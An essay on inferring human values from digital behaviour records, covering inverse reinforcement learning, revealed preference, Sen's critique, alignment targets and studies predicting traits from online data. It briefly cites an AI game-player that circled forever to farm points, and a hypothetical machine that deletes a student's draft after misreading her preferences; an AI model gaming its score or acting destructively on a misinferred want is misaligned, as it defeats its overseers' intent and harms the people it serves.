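# Learning human values from digital records of behaviour

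## What it means to learn values from behaviour

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research on making machines act in line with what people want or value. One proposal is that machines should learn what people want by observing what they do. Apps and online services already store a great deal of what people do, including their clicks, viewing time, purchases, posts, messages and ratings. This data makes up a person's behavioural record, and there is far more of it than of any other evidence about what people want.

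Inferring a person's values from a stored event takes several steps, and each can fail. For example, a log might record that someone opened a video at 11.40 at night. Inferring a preference from this entry, meaning a ranking of one option above another, requires an assumption about why people open videos. Inferring a value from that preference, meaning a lasting standard such as honesty or family by which a person judges options, requires further assumptions.

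### Why machines should infer goals

Most AI systems pursue an objective that a person has written down for them. In reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, which gives outcomes a numerical score that the machine learns to maximise. A machine can easily achieve a high score without fulfilling the purpose behind it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites a racing game called CoastRunners, in which an artificial player collected a high score by going round in circles forever and never finished the race. In an older, standard example, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold as well.

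Wording instructions more carefully helps only to a degree, because a list of what people want always turns out to have gaps. A profile of the computer scientist Stuart Russell in Quanta Magazine describes self-driving cars that stall in the streets of San Francisco when a plastic bag blows about in front of them, because their programmers told them to avoid contact with moving objects. Passengers also want to arrive, and without feeling sick.

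In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell concludes that people should stop giving machines fixed goals, and he proposes three principles instead. The first is that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The second is that it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

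The uncertainty is there for safety, and a small model called the off-switch game shows how it works. A robot, Robbie, can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie believes the room's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first and letting Harriet cancel is worth 18, because her veto turns every loss into a zero. Russell and his collaborators proved that, in general, a robot in this position prefers to let the human decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. The calculation assumes that Harriet knows what the room is worth to her. If she approves rooms that she will regret, some of the gain from asking disappears.

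"Behaviour" in Russell's principle includes what people say and write as well as the choices they make, so a machine that follows the principle has to take both into account. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he counts books among the sources from which a machine could form a general picture of human preferences, which it would then refine for each individual it interacts with.

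### Maya's ten nights

In an invented example used throughout, Maya can open a video app or go to sleep on each of ten nights. She opens the app on seven. She has also told a friend that she wants to sleep earlier. What should a machine infer about what Maya wants?

The usual tool for such a question is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell began to develop in 1998 and refined with Andrew Ng. It infers a reward function that would account for a set of actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds the actions that score best under a given reward function. In Maya's case, the reward function could be just two numbers, one for an evening with the app and one for an early night.

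The machine can't get such an answer from the ten nights alone. It also needs a choice model, an assumed rule for how a person's wants, beliefs and errors produce her actions. If the rule is that people mostly do what they want and occasionally slip, the app gets the higher number and the three early nights count as slips. If the rule is that tired people reach for whatever is closest, the seven nights Maya opened the app are weak evidence of what she wants and the three nights she put the phone down are much stronger evidence, so sleep may well get the higher number from the same record. Most work in the field uses some version of the first rule, with random errors that become rarer as more is at stake. Whether behaviour alone could ever settle which rule is right is a separate and harder problem.

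In the interview, Russell gives the example of a man at a cash machine. The man presses buttons and takes the money, and an onlooker assumes he wants cash. Then he steps back and does it all again, so the onlooker wonders whether he is trying to get round the withdrawal limit. Finally, the onlooker notices a camera crew and realises that the man is an actor doing another take. Russell describes a Bayesian form of the method that works in much the same way. It starts with a prior, an initial estimate of which aims are likely, and revises that estimate with each new observation. A log of button presses would not have included the camera crew, which was the observation that explained the man's behaviour.

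### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

Economists reached this idea well before computer scientists did. The consumer theory they developed in the 1870s rested on utility, meaning felt pleasure, which nobody could observe directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to do without it and define preference through choice, with no reference to mental states. Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization* that the core of the approach is a demand for consistency, under which a person who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is not available. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone by assuming that she chose what she wanted, whereas a stated preference is what she says she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson's proposal was highly influential, but economists have largely declined to adopt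 it in full, and the prevailing view is still that a preference is something in the mind.

Maya fails the consistency test within two weeks, because she sometimes chooses the app over sleep and sometimes chooses sleep, even though the two options are the same.

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) observes that a theorist who sees someone make conflicting choices must conclude either that she is inconsistent or that her preferences are changing, and that it is hard to tell which when time passes between the choices. His main complaint, however, concerns people whose choices are consistent. The theorist sees someone choose x over y, declares that she prefers x, and then defines her utility as a number that represents this preference. By that definition, anyone who chooses consistently is maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious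 militant. Sen grants that the theory has some content, since real people could turn out to be inconsistent, but it cannot distinguish a choice that serves the chooser from one that leaves her worse off.

He criticises the approach for presuming "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because we can learn what people prefer by asking them, as well as by watching them choose. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the person's own welfare is only one of them. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary that quotes the later pages of the essay, gives his test case. If the knowledge that others are being tortured makes you sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare is involved. If the knowledge leaves you feeling no worse, but you think the torture is wrong and act to stop it, you act from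 commitment, which in Sen's phrase "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

So choice, preference and welfare are three different things, and economic theory had used a single ranking to represent all three, as well as the person's idea of what ought to be done. Sen wanted more structure, including rankings of rankings. The commentary's example is someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" but still prefers lamb. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, and it can change what a person orders for dinner. Sen also held that observed choices could not provide evidence of such commitments, so it had to come from other sources, such as introspection and discussion. Maya's remark to her friend is evidence of that sort. It may express a plan or a meta-preference, or it may just be something people say to a friend when they are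 tired.

### What a machine could align with

If choice, preference and welfare differ, the instruction to align a machine with Maya is incomplete. Gabriel distinguishes six possible meanings. To see how they differ, suppose Maya asks her phone's assistant one night for "a video to help me sleep".

| Target | The machine does | With Maya's request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | It plays an eight-hour video with "sleep" in the title, at full brightness |
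| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | It plays something quiet, dims the screen and stops |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour suggests she prefers | It queues the clips that she watched on the other nights |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | It may play nothing, if a clear-headed Maya would have skipped the video |
| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | It favours sleep, even on a night when she would rather have the video |
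| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | It also keeps the volume down for the neighbour behind the thin wall |

Gabriel objects to every candidate. Following instructions risks the Midas problem. Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or malicious, and a fast machine will meet situations for which nobody has formed an intention. Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data exist and economists have studied the method for decades. But they are least informative about rare situations, such as emergencies, where a mistake may matter most. People also want things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction, and some want to harm others. Gabriel adds, following Sen, that deprived people may have learned to want little.

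Informed preferences remove some of these errors, but nobody can observe what Maya would want with all the facts and a clear head. To infer it from her actual behaviour, the machine needs a corrective filter, which somebody has to design. A perfectly well-informed person can also still want to hurt herself. An account based on interests handles self-harm better, and Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about the main ingredients of a good life (health, security, education, relationships and so on) than about what rationality demands. But such an account leaves out what a person is entitled to do. For example, stealing may be in her interest even if she has no right to do it.

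He favours values, in the form of principles that combine some deference to the person with limits on what the machine may do. The difficulty then becomes deciding who picks the principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises his definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes that values are the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that only serve some further end. Under that definition, one can at least ask Maya which considerations mattered to her on a given night. The definition is close to the one given at the start of this section and much narrower than Gabriel's, which concerns what is good or bad in general.

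Most technical research has settled on preferences without much discussion of the alternatives. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They found that 82% used preferences to represent values, while 9% started from principles, and that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The sample probably overstates the focus on preferences, because it consists of papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The readers also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value. Even with generous allowance for both problems, the pattern is clear. The preferences in these papers typically come from human raters, or other AI models, picking the better of two answers to a prompt. That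 is very different from a record of ten nights of someone's life, but the inference has the same form, from a choice to a score for what people want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the underlying outlook "preferentist". One of its four theses is that a person's behaviour is well described as an approximate attempt to maximise a utility function that represents her preferences. Inferring what people want from records of what they do depends on that thesis. Gabriel adds an objection that would hold even if the thesis were true. Facts about what people do don't establish what a machine ought to do, so a machine cannot become ethical merely by learning from existing choices, however many there are. Behaviour therefore cannot be the final authority, but it can still serve as evidence, which is the more modest role that Russell's wording gives it.

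### Where the inference runs into trouble

Maya's case presents three difficulties. First, she told her friend she wants to sleep, but she watches video on seven nights out of ten. A machine that learns from only her remark or only the log leaves out the other. Second, she may want both an hour to herself at the end of the day and a decent night's rest. These wants conflict, and her words and deeds may each express part of what she wants. Third, her judgement may be impaired. If she is exhausted when she picks up the phone, she may make a choice she would reject with a clear head, and the same record could come from someone who is drunk or ill.

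Russell told Quanta Magazine that he sees two major challenges for his approach. Human behaviour is "so far from being rational" that it could be very hard to reconstruct the preferences beneath it, and those preferences change, both over a lifetime and from one mood to the next. He suggests that machines could also learn people's meta-preferences, especially which ways of changing their preferences people would find acceptable, so that the machines do not end up serving or strengthening people's worst impulses.

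A machine built on his principles could also ask Maya. It would have to choose when to ask, because she may answer differently at 11.40 at night than at breakfast.

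## What apps record and what the record leaves out

The video app stores an event each time Maya does something in it, such as opening or pausing a clip. It stores nothing on the three nights when she went straight to sleep. No app stores the list used so far, which shows her ten nights as choices between an app and sleep. Turning the events into choices requires further facts, which the app may never have collected.

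### What a feed or a shop logs

The social network X released the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to X, a model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. A newsletter article, *X just open sourced its algorithm*, lists nineteen predicted actions. Fifteen raise a post's score, including liking it, replying, opening the author's profile, enlarging a photo, sending the post in a private message and lingering over it. Marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting lower the score. The exact number of predictions is uncertain, since a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, puts it at about sixty.

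The system scores a post by multiplying the probability of each action by a weight and adding up the results. With invented weights of 1 for a like and −50 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The user does not set the weights, which determine how many likes it takes to outweigh a block.

Each kind of event leaves something open.

| Event | What the log holds | What it leaves open |
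|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | Seconds that an item stayed on the screen | Whether anyone was watching |
| Click | The item and the time | Whether the item was what the person expected |
| Like, share or follow | The item or account | Whether she meant it for herself, the author or her friends |
| Purchase | The product and the price | Whom she bought it for, and what else she considered |
| Post or message | The text | What she thought but did not write |
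| Rating | A number of stars | What people who gave no rating thought |
| Block or report | The post or its author | Whether she objects to the post, the person or the subject |

Logs that researchers collect can contain even less detail. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, recruited 7,633 Americans who allowed them to log a month of web browsing or phone use. For privacy, the researchers stored the name of each website but not the page, so two people who read different Wikipedia articles for the same length of time look identical in the data. On phones, they counted an app as in use whenever it was open in the foreground. If Maya fell asleep with a clip paused on the screen, she could look like a heavy user of the app.

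### From an event to a choice

Samuelson infers a preference when a person takes A while B is available. A log entry such as "clip A, 11.40" records A but not B. If Maya was deciding between the app and sleep, the entry is evidence about her preference between those two. If she had already decided to watch something, it is evidence about her preference between clip A and whatever else was on the screen. The log does not record a choice, because without the other options an observer cannot say what she preferred clip A to.

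Event counts are a poor measure of what a person likes unless the record also includes what the app offered. Suppose Maya opens 20 cooking clips in a week. If her feed offered 25 cooking clips among 1,000 others, she has a marked taste for cooking. If it offered 500 cooking clips and nothing else, the same 20 opens mean she turned down 96% of them.

Position on the screen also distorts the counts, because people can only open what they notice. The chance that someone opens an item is roughly the chance that they notice it multiplied by the chance that they open it once they have noticed it. Suppose 90% of visitors notice the item at the top of a page and 10% of those open it, which makes 9 clicks per hundred visitors. If 20% notice an item further down and 30% of those open it, that item gets 6. The top item gets more clicks, although people who noticed the lower one were three times as likely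 to open it. To correct for this, a service has to store what it displayed and in what order, and it helps to shuffle the order occasionally.

Some entries involve no action by the user. With autoplay on, the next clip starts when the last one ends, and the app records a view without Maya doing anything. Default settings are ambiguous too. If Maya has never switched autoplay off, she may like it or she may not know she can turn it off, and the stored setting is the same either way. Events are also recorded by account, and several people may use one account. If Maya's nephew watches cartoons on her tablet, a machine that treats the account as one person will infer that Maya likes cartoons.

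Maya picks a clip by its title and picture, before she has seen it, so her click is evidence about what she expected. If a clip titled "Ten minutes to fall asleep" turns out to be a loud mattress advertisement, she may close it after five seconds. A log that includes viewing time would show that she closed it early, but in a log of clicks alone the clip would look like a success.

The largest gap in the record is everything that happens outside the app. A night with no entry could mean that the person went to bed early, read a novel, used a different app or had a flat battery. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study in which Junco installed tracking software on the computers of 49 students. The students reported an average of 145 minutes of Facebook a day, while the software logged 26. The software did not cover their phones, so nobody can tell how much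 of the difference was exaggeration and how much was Facebook use on another device.

Even a perfect log of every device would not show what a person would have done instead of using them. Maya's record is the same whether she would otherwise have lain awake until one o'clock or been asleep by midnight. In the first case she lost little sleep by using the app and may have found it a comfort, but in the second she lost a good deal.

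### Acting before an audience

People also behave differently when others can see them. A public like may reflect concern for reputation as much as taste. This could be tested after June 2024, when X stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, collected 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, covering the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. Some accounts were risky to endorse in public, such as those of politicians, people listed as extremists and performers on the subscription site OnlyFans. Others were safe, such as those of singers and gamers. If fear for their reputation had been holding people back, likes for the risky accounts should have risen relative both to likes for the safe ones and to reposts, which stayed public.

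Neither comparison showed a detectable rise. The researchers also asked 203 users how likely they were to like various posts in public and in private. Some, particularly those with more education and income, said they were modestly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the group's average did not change significantly.

This is decent evidence against the idea that people approve of far more posts than they are willing to like publicly. It is weaker evidence that audiences don't matter. The author of a post could still see who liked it, four weeks is a short time for habits to change, and total likes don't show whether individuals changed what they liked. Posts also stayed public, and people write them for others to read.

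### People who leave little trace

A model trained on digital records learns most from the people who produce the most records. Kalimeri and colleagues found that their predictions became unreliable for people who had visited fewer than about thirty websites, so they dropped those 446 people from the browsing analysis. This was statistically reasonable, but light users may care about different things than heavy users do.

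There is some evidence that people who click "like" often differ from those who seldom do. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, compared ten years of Facebook Page Likes from 601 users with their answers to a short personality test. People who described themselves as more conscientious, meaning organised and dependable, tended to have liked fewer pages, with an average correlation of −0.15. The effect is small, and the study left out anyone without ten years of Likes. Still, a system that weights people by their activity will tend to neglect the preferences of those who seldom click "like".

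### Where the record beats memory

Despite these gaps, logs are much better than memory at establishing how much people do. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use, with a combined sample of 52,007. The correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean that reports and logs rose and fell together perfectly. The average self-report came within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. Of the rest, 23 were overestimates and 23 were underestimates, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed percentage.

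Later work suggests that the accuracy of self-reports may depend on when people are asked. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared logged and self-reported use for 495 adolescents. Phones logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media a day. The adolescents' own estimates averaged 1.44 hours when they were asked about the past year and 1.63 hours when they were asked after a period of tracking. The second figure nearly matches the logged average, but individual errors can cancel out in an average.

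These studies tested people's memory for quantities, so they don't show that people are poor judges of what they want. Parry and colleagues also looked at questionnaires on problematic use, such as excessive phone use, and found that the answers correlated with logged use at only 0.25. So people who worry about their phone use are not necessarily the heaviest users. Maya's complaint that she watches too much may be good evidence that she would like to watch less, even if it is a poor estimate of her hours.

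### Predicting clicks and predicting opinions

The evidence differs for three claims that enthusiasts for behavioural data often conflate: that a machine can predict a person's next click, that it can predict her traits or opinions, and that it can identify what she values.

X's feed model is built to predict the next click, and a system can do that well without modelling what is good for the user. A program that predicted "opens the app" every night would be right about Maya seven times out of ten, whether she loved her evenings on the app or regretted every one of them.

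Researchers test whether a machine can predict opinions by comparing its predictions with survey answers. In *ALPHA*, presented at the AAAI conference, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue that surveys are expensive and fewer people now answer them, and that the people whose feedback trains language models tend to be young, liberal and well educated. Behavioural data, they argue, is plentiful and covers a broader public. They collected about 1.5 million advertisements from Meta's public advertising library, which breaks down each one's audience by region, age and sex.

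One study first checked whether groups that resemble each other in advertising data also resemble each other in opinions. For each pair of regions, it measured the similarity of the advertisements they received and of their answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The correlation between the two measures was 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of groups defined by age and sex.

They then turned the advertisements into about 50 million training examples. In some, a language model had to predict which group an advertisement had appealed to most. In others, it had to write an advertisement for a given group, adapt one for a different group or make a weak one more effective. Finally, they tested the trained models on 14,554 Pew questions, without having trained them on any survey answers. One score measured how closely a model's answers matched the spread of American public opinion. It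 rose from 83.6 to 85.2 for the smallest model, from 81.2 to 85.8 for a medium-sized one and from 85.1 to 86.7 for the largest.

These gains are real, and they extended to subjects that the advertisements barely covered, but they are modest because the models already scored above 80 before they were trained on the advertisements. On surveys from March to August 2023, which are more recent than the original models' training data, the largest model improved by only about a quarter of a point. The training also included ordinary chat data and a second set of behavioural data, so the advertisements may not account for all of the improvement.

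A more basic problem is that the library records who received each advertisement, not who clicked on it or liked it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that delivery depends partly on whom the advertiser targeted, but they adjust only for the size of each group. If a company pays to show an advertisement for hearing aids to people over 65, the data will suggest that this group has a strong interest in hearing aids, whether or not any of them looked at the advertisement. Some of what the models learned may therefore be what advertisers believe about their audiences rather than what those audiences did. Advertisers have good reason to get this right, which may be why the method works.

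The method also learns about groups, not individuals. Even with a correlation of 0.87 between pairs of regions, people within each region may disagree widely. If 60% of young women in Maya's region support a policy, a model that has learned this can reasonably start by guessing that Maya supports it, but the same guess will be wrong for 40% of the young women in her region.

### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

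In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published a study of more than 58,000 Facebook users that made famous the idea of predicting people's traits from their Likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes the method. The researchers built a table of users against about 55,000 possible Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked something, and compressed it into 100 components, each summarising a pattern of Likes that tended to occur together. They then used the components to predict what users had reported about themselves.

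The model predicted some characteristics very well. It could tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 93% of the time, and a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time. It predicted personality less well. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and measured scores for the five main personality traits. A correlation of 0.40 means that the two measures share 16% of their variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would rank two random people correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

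Later work has confirmed these results without improving on them much. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and another by Marengo and Montag in 2020 put the average at about 0.3, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. Accuracy rose when researchers combined several kinds of data. The ten-year study by Marengo and Settanni found much weaker links, of 0.10 to 0.15 at best, and no notable ones for agreeableness or emotional stability. But it compared each trait with one topic of interest at a time, whereas the earlier models combined all of a person's Likes, so the lower figures don't show that the effect has weakened. Most of the links were stable over the decade, which suggests that Likes reflect personality weakly but persistently.

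### Predicting what someone values

Values have proved harder to predict than personality. Kalimeri and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. They split the participants into high and low scorers on each value and tried to predict each person's group from their browsing and phone use. Given one high scorer and one low scorer, their models correctly identified the high scorer about 60% of the time. When the models had to distinguish a man from a woman, they were right 90% of the time.

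The data were coarse, which explains some of this. Visits to a news site can suggest someone's politics, but a month of website names contains little about how they treat their friends. The researchers add that people may express moral commitments only on particular occasions, and more often in words than through the sites they visit. But words alone may not be enough, since an earlier study they cite, by Chen and colleagues, predicted values from the language of social media posts and scored between 56% and 61%.

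Both studies also checked their predictions against questionnaires. If someone's browsing suggests that she cares little for tradition but her answers suggest that she cares a great deal, the prediction is counted as wrong. That may be fair, but it assumes that people's answers describe their values correctly. These studies therefore can't show that behaviour reveals values people fail to report.

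Reading values directly from posts is also difficult because readers disagree about which values a post expresses. For *Whose Values?* (ICWSM 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts from X. After training and a short test, each person rated how strongly thirty posts expressed each of 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's list. The researchers compared the ratings using a rank correlation, where 1 means two raters put the values in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

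| One person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a language model, without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on averaged ratings | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most posts express few of the 19 values, so many ratings are zero and a small difference can reorder the whole list. Epstein and colleagues advise comparing the figures rather than reading them as absolute scores. The disagreement is still substantial. One rater of a post about a solar storm praised the author for sharing the news, while another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights.

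To adjust the model to each person, the researchers asked everyone the same 25 questions about how strongly a given post reflected a given value. They chose the posts and values that had divided people most in a pilot study. Adjusting the model with the answers raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. But most of the model's advantage over another human rater came from training it earlier on averaged ratings, which smooth out the quirks of individual raters. Personal calibration helped most with values such as humility and caring, on which people disagreed most.

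For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value also predicted how strongly they saw it in other people's posts. A label therefore reflects the rater as well as the text, and it does not establish what the post's author cares about. Nor would predicting exactly what Maya sees in a post about early nights show whether she wants one herself.

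## From recorded choices to inferred preferences

Suppose we have the missing facts, and Maya's record is a clean list of choices between the same two options. She chose the app on seven nights and sleep on three. Inverse reinforcement learning can then compare possible explanations of her choices by how probable each explanation would make this list.

### The calculation

The machine starts with several candidate reward functions, each a guess about what Maya wants. For each candidate, it uses a choice model to calculate how probable each of her actions would be if that candidate were true. It multiplies these probabilities to get the candidate's likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record if that candidate were true. It then multiplies each likelihood by the candidate's prior probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled figures are the posterior, the probability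 of each candidate given the record.

The usual choice model, called Boltzmann-rational, turns the rule that people mostly do what they want and occasionally slip into a formula:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is the utility or reward of that option, and ∝ means "proportional to". The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β rises she comes ever closer to choosing the better option every time. With only two options, the formula gives the odds directly:

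P(app) / P(sleep) = exp(β[U(app) − U(sleep)])

The table applies this to Maya, with β set to 1 and three candidates that start out equally probable.

| Candidate | U(app) − U(sleep) | Chance of the app each night | Likelihood of the ten nights | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the app | +0.85 | 70% | 0.00222 | 68% |
| She is indifferent | 0 | 50% | 0.00098 | 30% |
| She prefers sleep | −0.85 | 30% | 0.00008 | 2% |

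All three likelihoods are tiny because any particular sequence of ten nights is improbable. Only their ratios matter. The record is about 30 times as probable if Maya prefers the app as it is if she prefers sleep.

The prior can include other evidence, such as Maya's remark to her friend. If the remark is used to set a prior of 80% for "she prefers sleep" and 10% for each of the other hypotheses, the posterior still favours the app by 59% to 16%. Under this choice model, every night counts as independent evidence, so a long enough log will outweigh almost any remark.

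A machine can also consider every possible difference in utility, instead of just three. The best-fitting value is the one that makes the predicted odds equal the observed odds of 7 to 3:

β[U(app) − U(sleep)] = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

With only ten nights of data, a rough 95% interval around this estimate runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so Maya could slightly prefer sleep and have had an unusual fortnight. A hundred nights with the same proportion of choices would narrow the interval to between about 0.4 and 1.3.

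### Strong wants and steady choices

However many nights we recorded, we could not separate β from the difference in utility, because the formula contains only their product. If β is 10, Maya chooses very steadily and the app is worth just 0.085 more to her than sleep. If β is 0.1, she chooses erratically and the app is worth 8.5 more. Both descriptions predict that she picks the app seven nights in ten, so her choices alone cannot show which is correct.

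The level of the utilities is also undetermined, since adding 100 to the utility of both options leaves the choices unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the machine-learning methods with older models from economics, cites a similar ambiguity in a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng. They showed that a machine can learn enough about an expert's behaviour to imitate it without being able to recover a unique set of weights for what the expert cares about.

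For some purposes, the ambiguity about β is harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a machine using the Boltzmann model with the wrong β will still rank all possible courses of action correctly, provided the rest of the model is right and the machine has unlimited data. If the machine only has to decide whether Maya would rather have the app or sleep, it does not need to know β.

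A machine that assumes a constant β can get the order of someone's preferences wrong if β differs from one set of choices to another. Suppose Maya picks the app over sleep 70% of the time late at night, when she is tired and her β is 0.5. In the afternoon her β is 2, and she picks the app over a novel 80% of the time. Her true utility for sleep is then 1.69 below her utility for the app, while the novel is only 0.69 below it, so she prefers the novel to sleep. A machine that assumes a β of 1 throughout will place sleep 0.85 below the app and the novel 1.39 below it, and so infer that she prefers sleep to the novel.

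*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the expected reliability of each judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on raters' choices between answers. Some earlier methods set one β for a whole type of question. If a question tends to mislead people, such a method gives less weight to everyone who answered it, including those who avoided the mistake. The 2026 method helps only if the machine has some independent way to tell which judgements are reliable.

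### Errors that lean one way

The Boltzmann model has a more serious problem that adjusting β can't solve. For any positive β, the option a person chooses more often gets the higher utility. The model therefore allows for mistakes but assumes they are always in the minority.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A Boltzmann model would predict her behaviour well, but it would also imply that she prefers smoking, and each cigarette would strengthen that inference. A longer record would not correct the mistake, because her errors are systematic and would not cancel out as random errors do.

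A machine that allows for systematic error in people's choices can still attribute a choice to the wrong error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. A machine that attributed the late nights to a weakness for short-term pleasure might decide that the student enjoys writing at night, and could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

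According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), ignoring human biases also causes practical problems. Artificial players that learn by playing with copies of themselves do badly when they play with people, especially in cooperative tasks.

### Why people abandon their plans

The first systematic error that Evans and colleagues modelled was time inconsistency, in which a person makes a plan and abandons it when the tempting option comes near, although she has learned nothing new. The standard account of this is hyperbolic discounting. A reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only a fraction of its full value:

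1 / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how steeply the person discounts the future. For example, when k = 1 and delay is measured in days, the person might choose between $100 on one day and $110 the day after.

| Offer | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100 / 1 = 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100 / 31 = 3.23 | 110 / 32 = 3.44 | $110 |

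Someone who chooses the $110 a month ahead will switch to the $100 as the date approaches. The two offers are equally attractive to her when the $100 is nine days away, and after that she prefers the $100, even though the offers haven't changed. With these sums, any k above 0.1 produces a reversal.

Most models in reinforcement learning use exponential discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor γ for each day of delay. The $110 is then worth 1.1 × γ times as much as the $100, however far away both are. A person who discounts this way may be impatient, but she never reverses her choice merely because time has passed.

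The same arithmetic could explain Maya's ten nights. Suppose the video is worth 6 to her and she enjoys it at once, while a good night's rest is worth 10 but benefits her a day later. At 11.40 at night, with k = 1, the video counts for 6 and the rest for 5, so she opens the app. The day before, the video counts for 3 and the rest for 3.3, so she can sincerely tell her friend that she will go to bed early tomorrow and still open the app the next night. A machine with this choice model could infer that she values sleep more, from the same record that led the Boltzmann model to the opposite answer.

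A person's choices depend greatly on whether she foresees her own change of mind. A naive agent assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now, whereas a sophisticated agent predicts the change. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, prefers the cafe and takes the shortest route to it. The route passes a donut store, and when she gets close she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar preferences, but she knows she would give in on that route and takes a longer one. If the short route were the only one, she would either settle for the nearest donut store at the outset or, if she valued the cafe enough to be sure of resisting, walk past the donut store to the cafe.

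In the formal model, both agents choose by a Boltzmann rule and discount future rewards hyperbolically. When Alice plans, she predicts her later choices by measuring delays from the present, so she expects the donut she will pass in ten minutes to matter as little to her then as it does now. Beth resets the delay to zero for each future choice, as will actually happen when she gets there.

Other models explain such reversals with two decision systems, one impulsive and one deliberate, instead of a single system that discounts steeply.

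### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

The second kind of systematic error is false belief. Beth's long detour could also be the route of someone who was walking to the noodle shop, found it closed and carried on to the cafe. If that person strongly believed that the shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew that it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether she likes them.

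Evans and colleagues therefore had their program jointly infer what the person wanted, what she believed, how steeply she discounted the future, how noisy her choices were, and whether she was naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. The program assigned equal prior probability across a bounded range of values for each item, calculated the probability of the observed walk under each combination of values, and obtained a posterior distribution over the combinations.

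In this approach, wants and biases constrain each other. Alice's walk makes sense if her choices are very noisy. It also makes sense if she is naive, but then she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it. She can't value it very much more, or she would have walked past the donut store. The machine ends up with a set of possible combinations of wants and biases.

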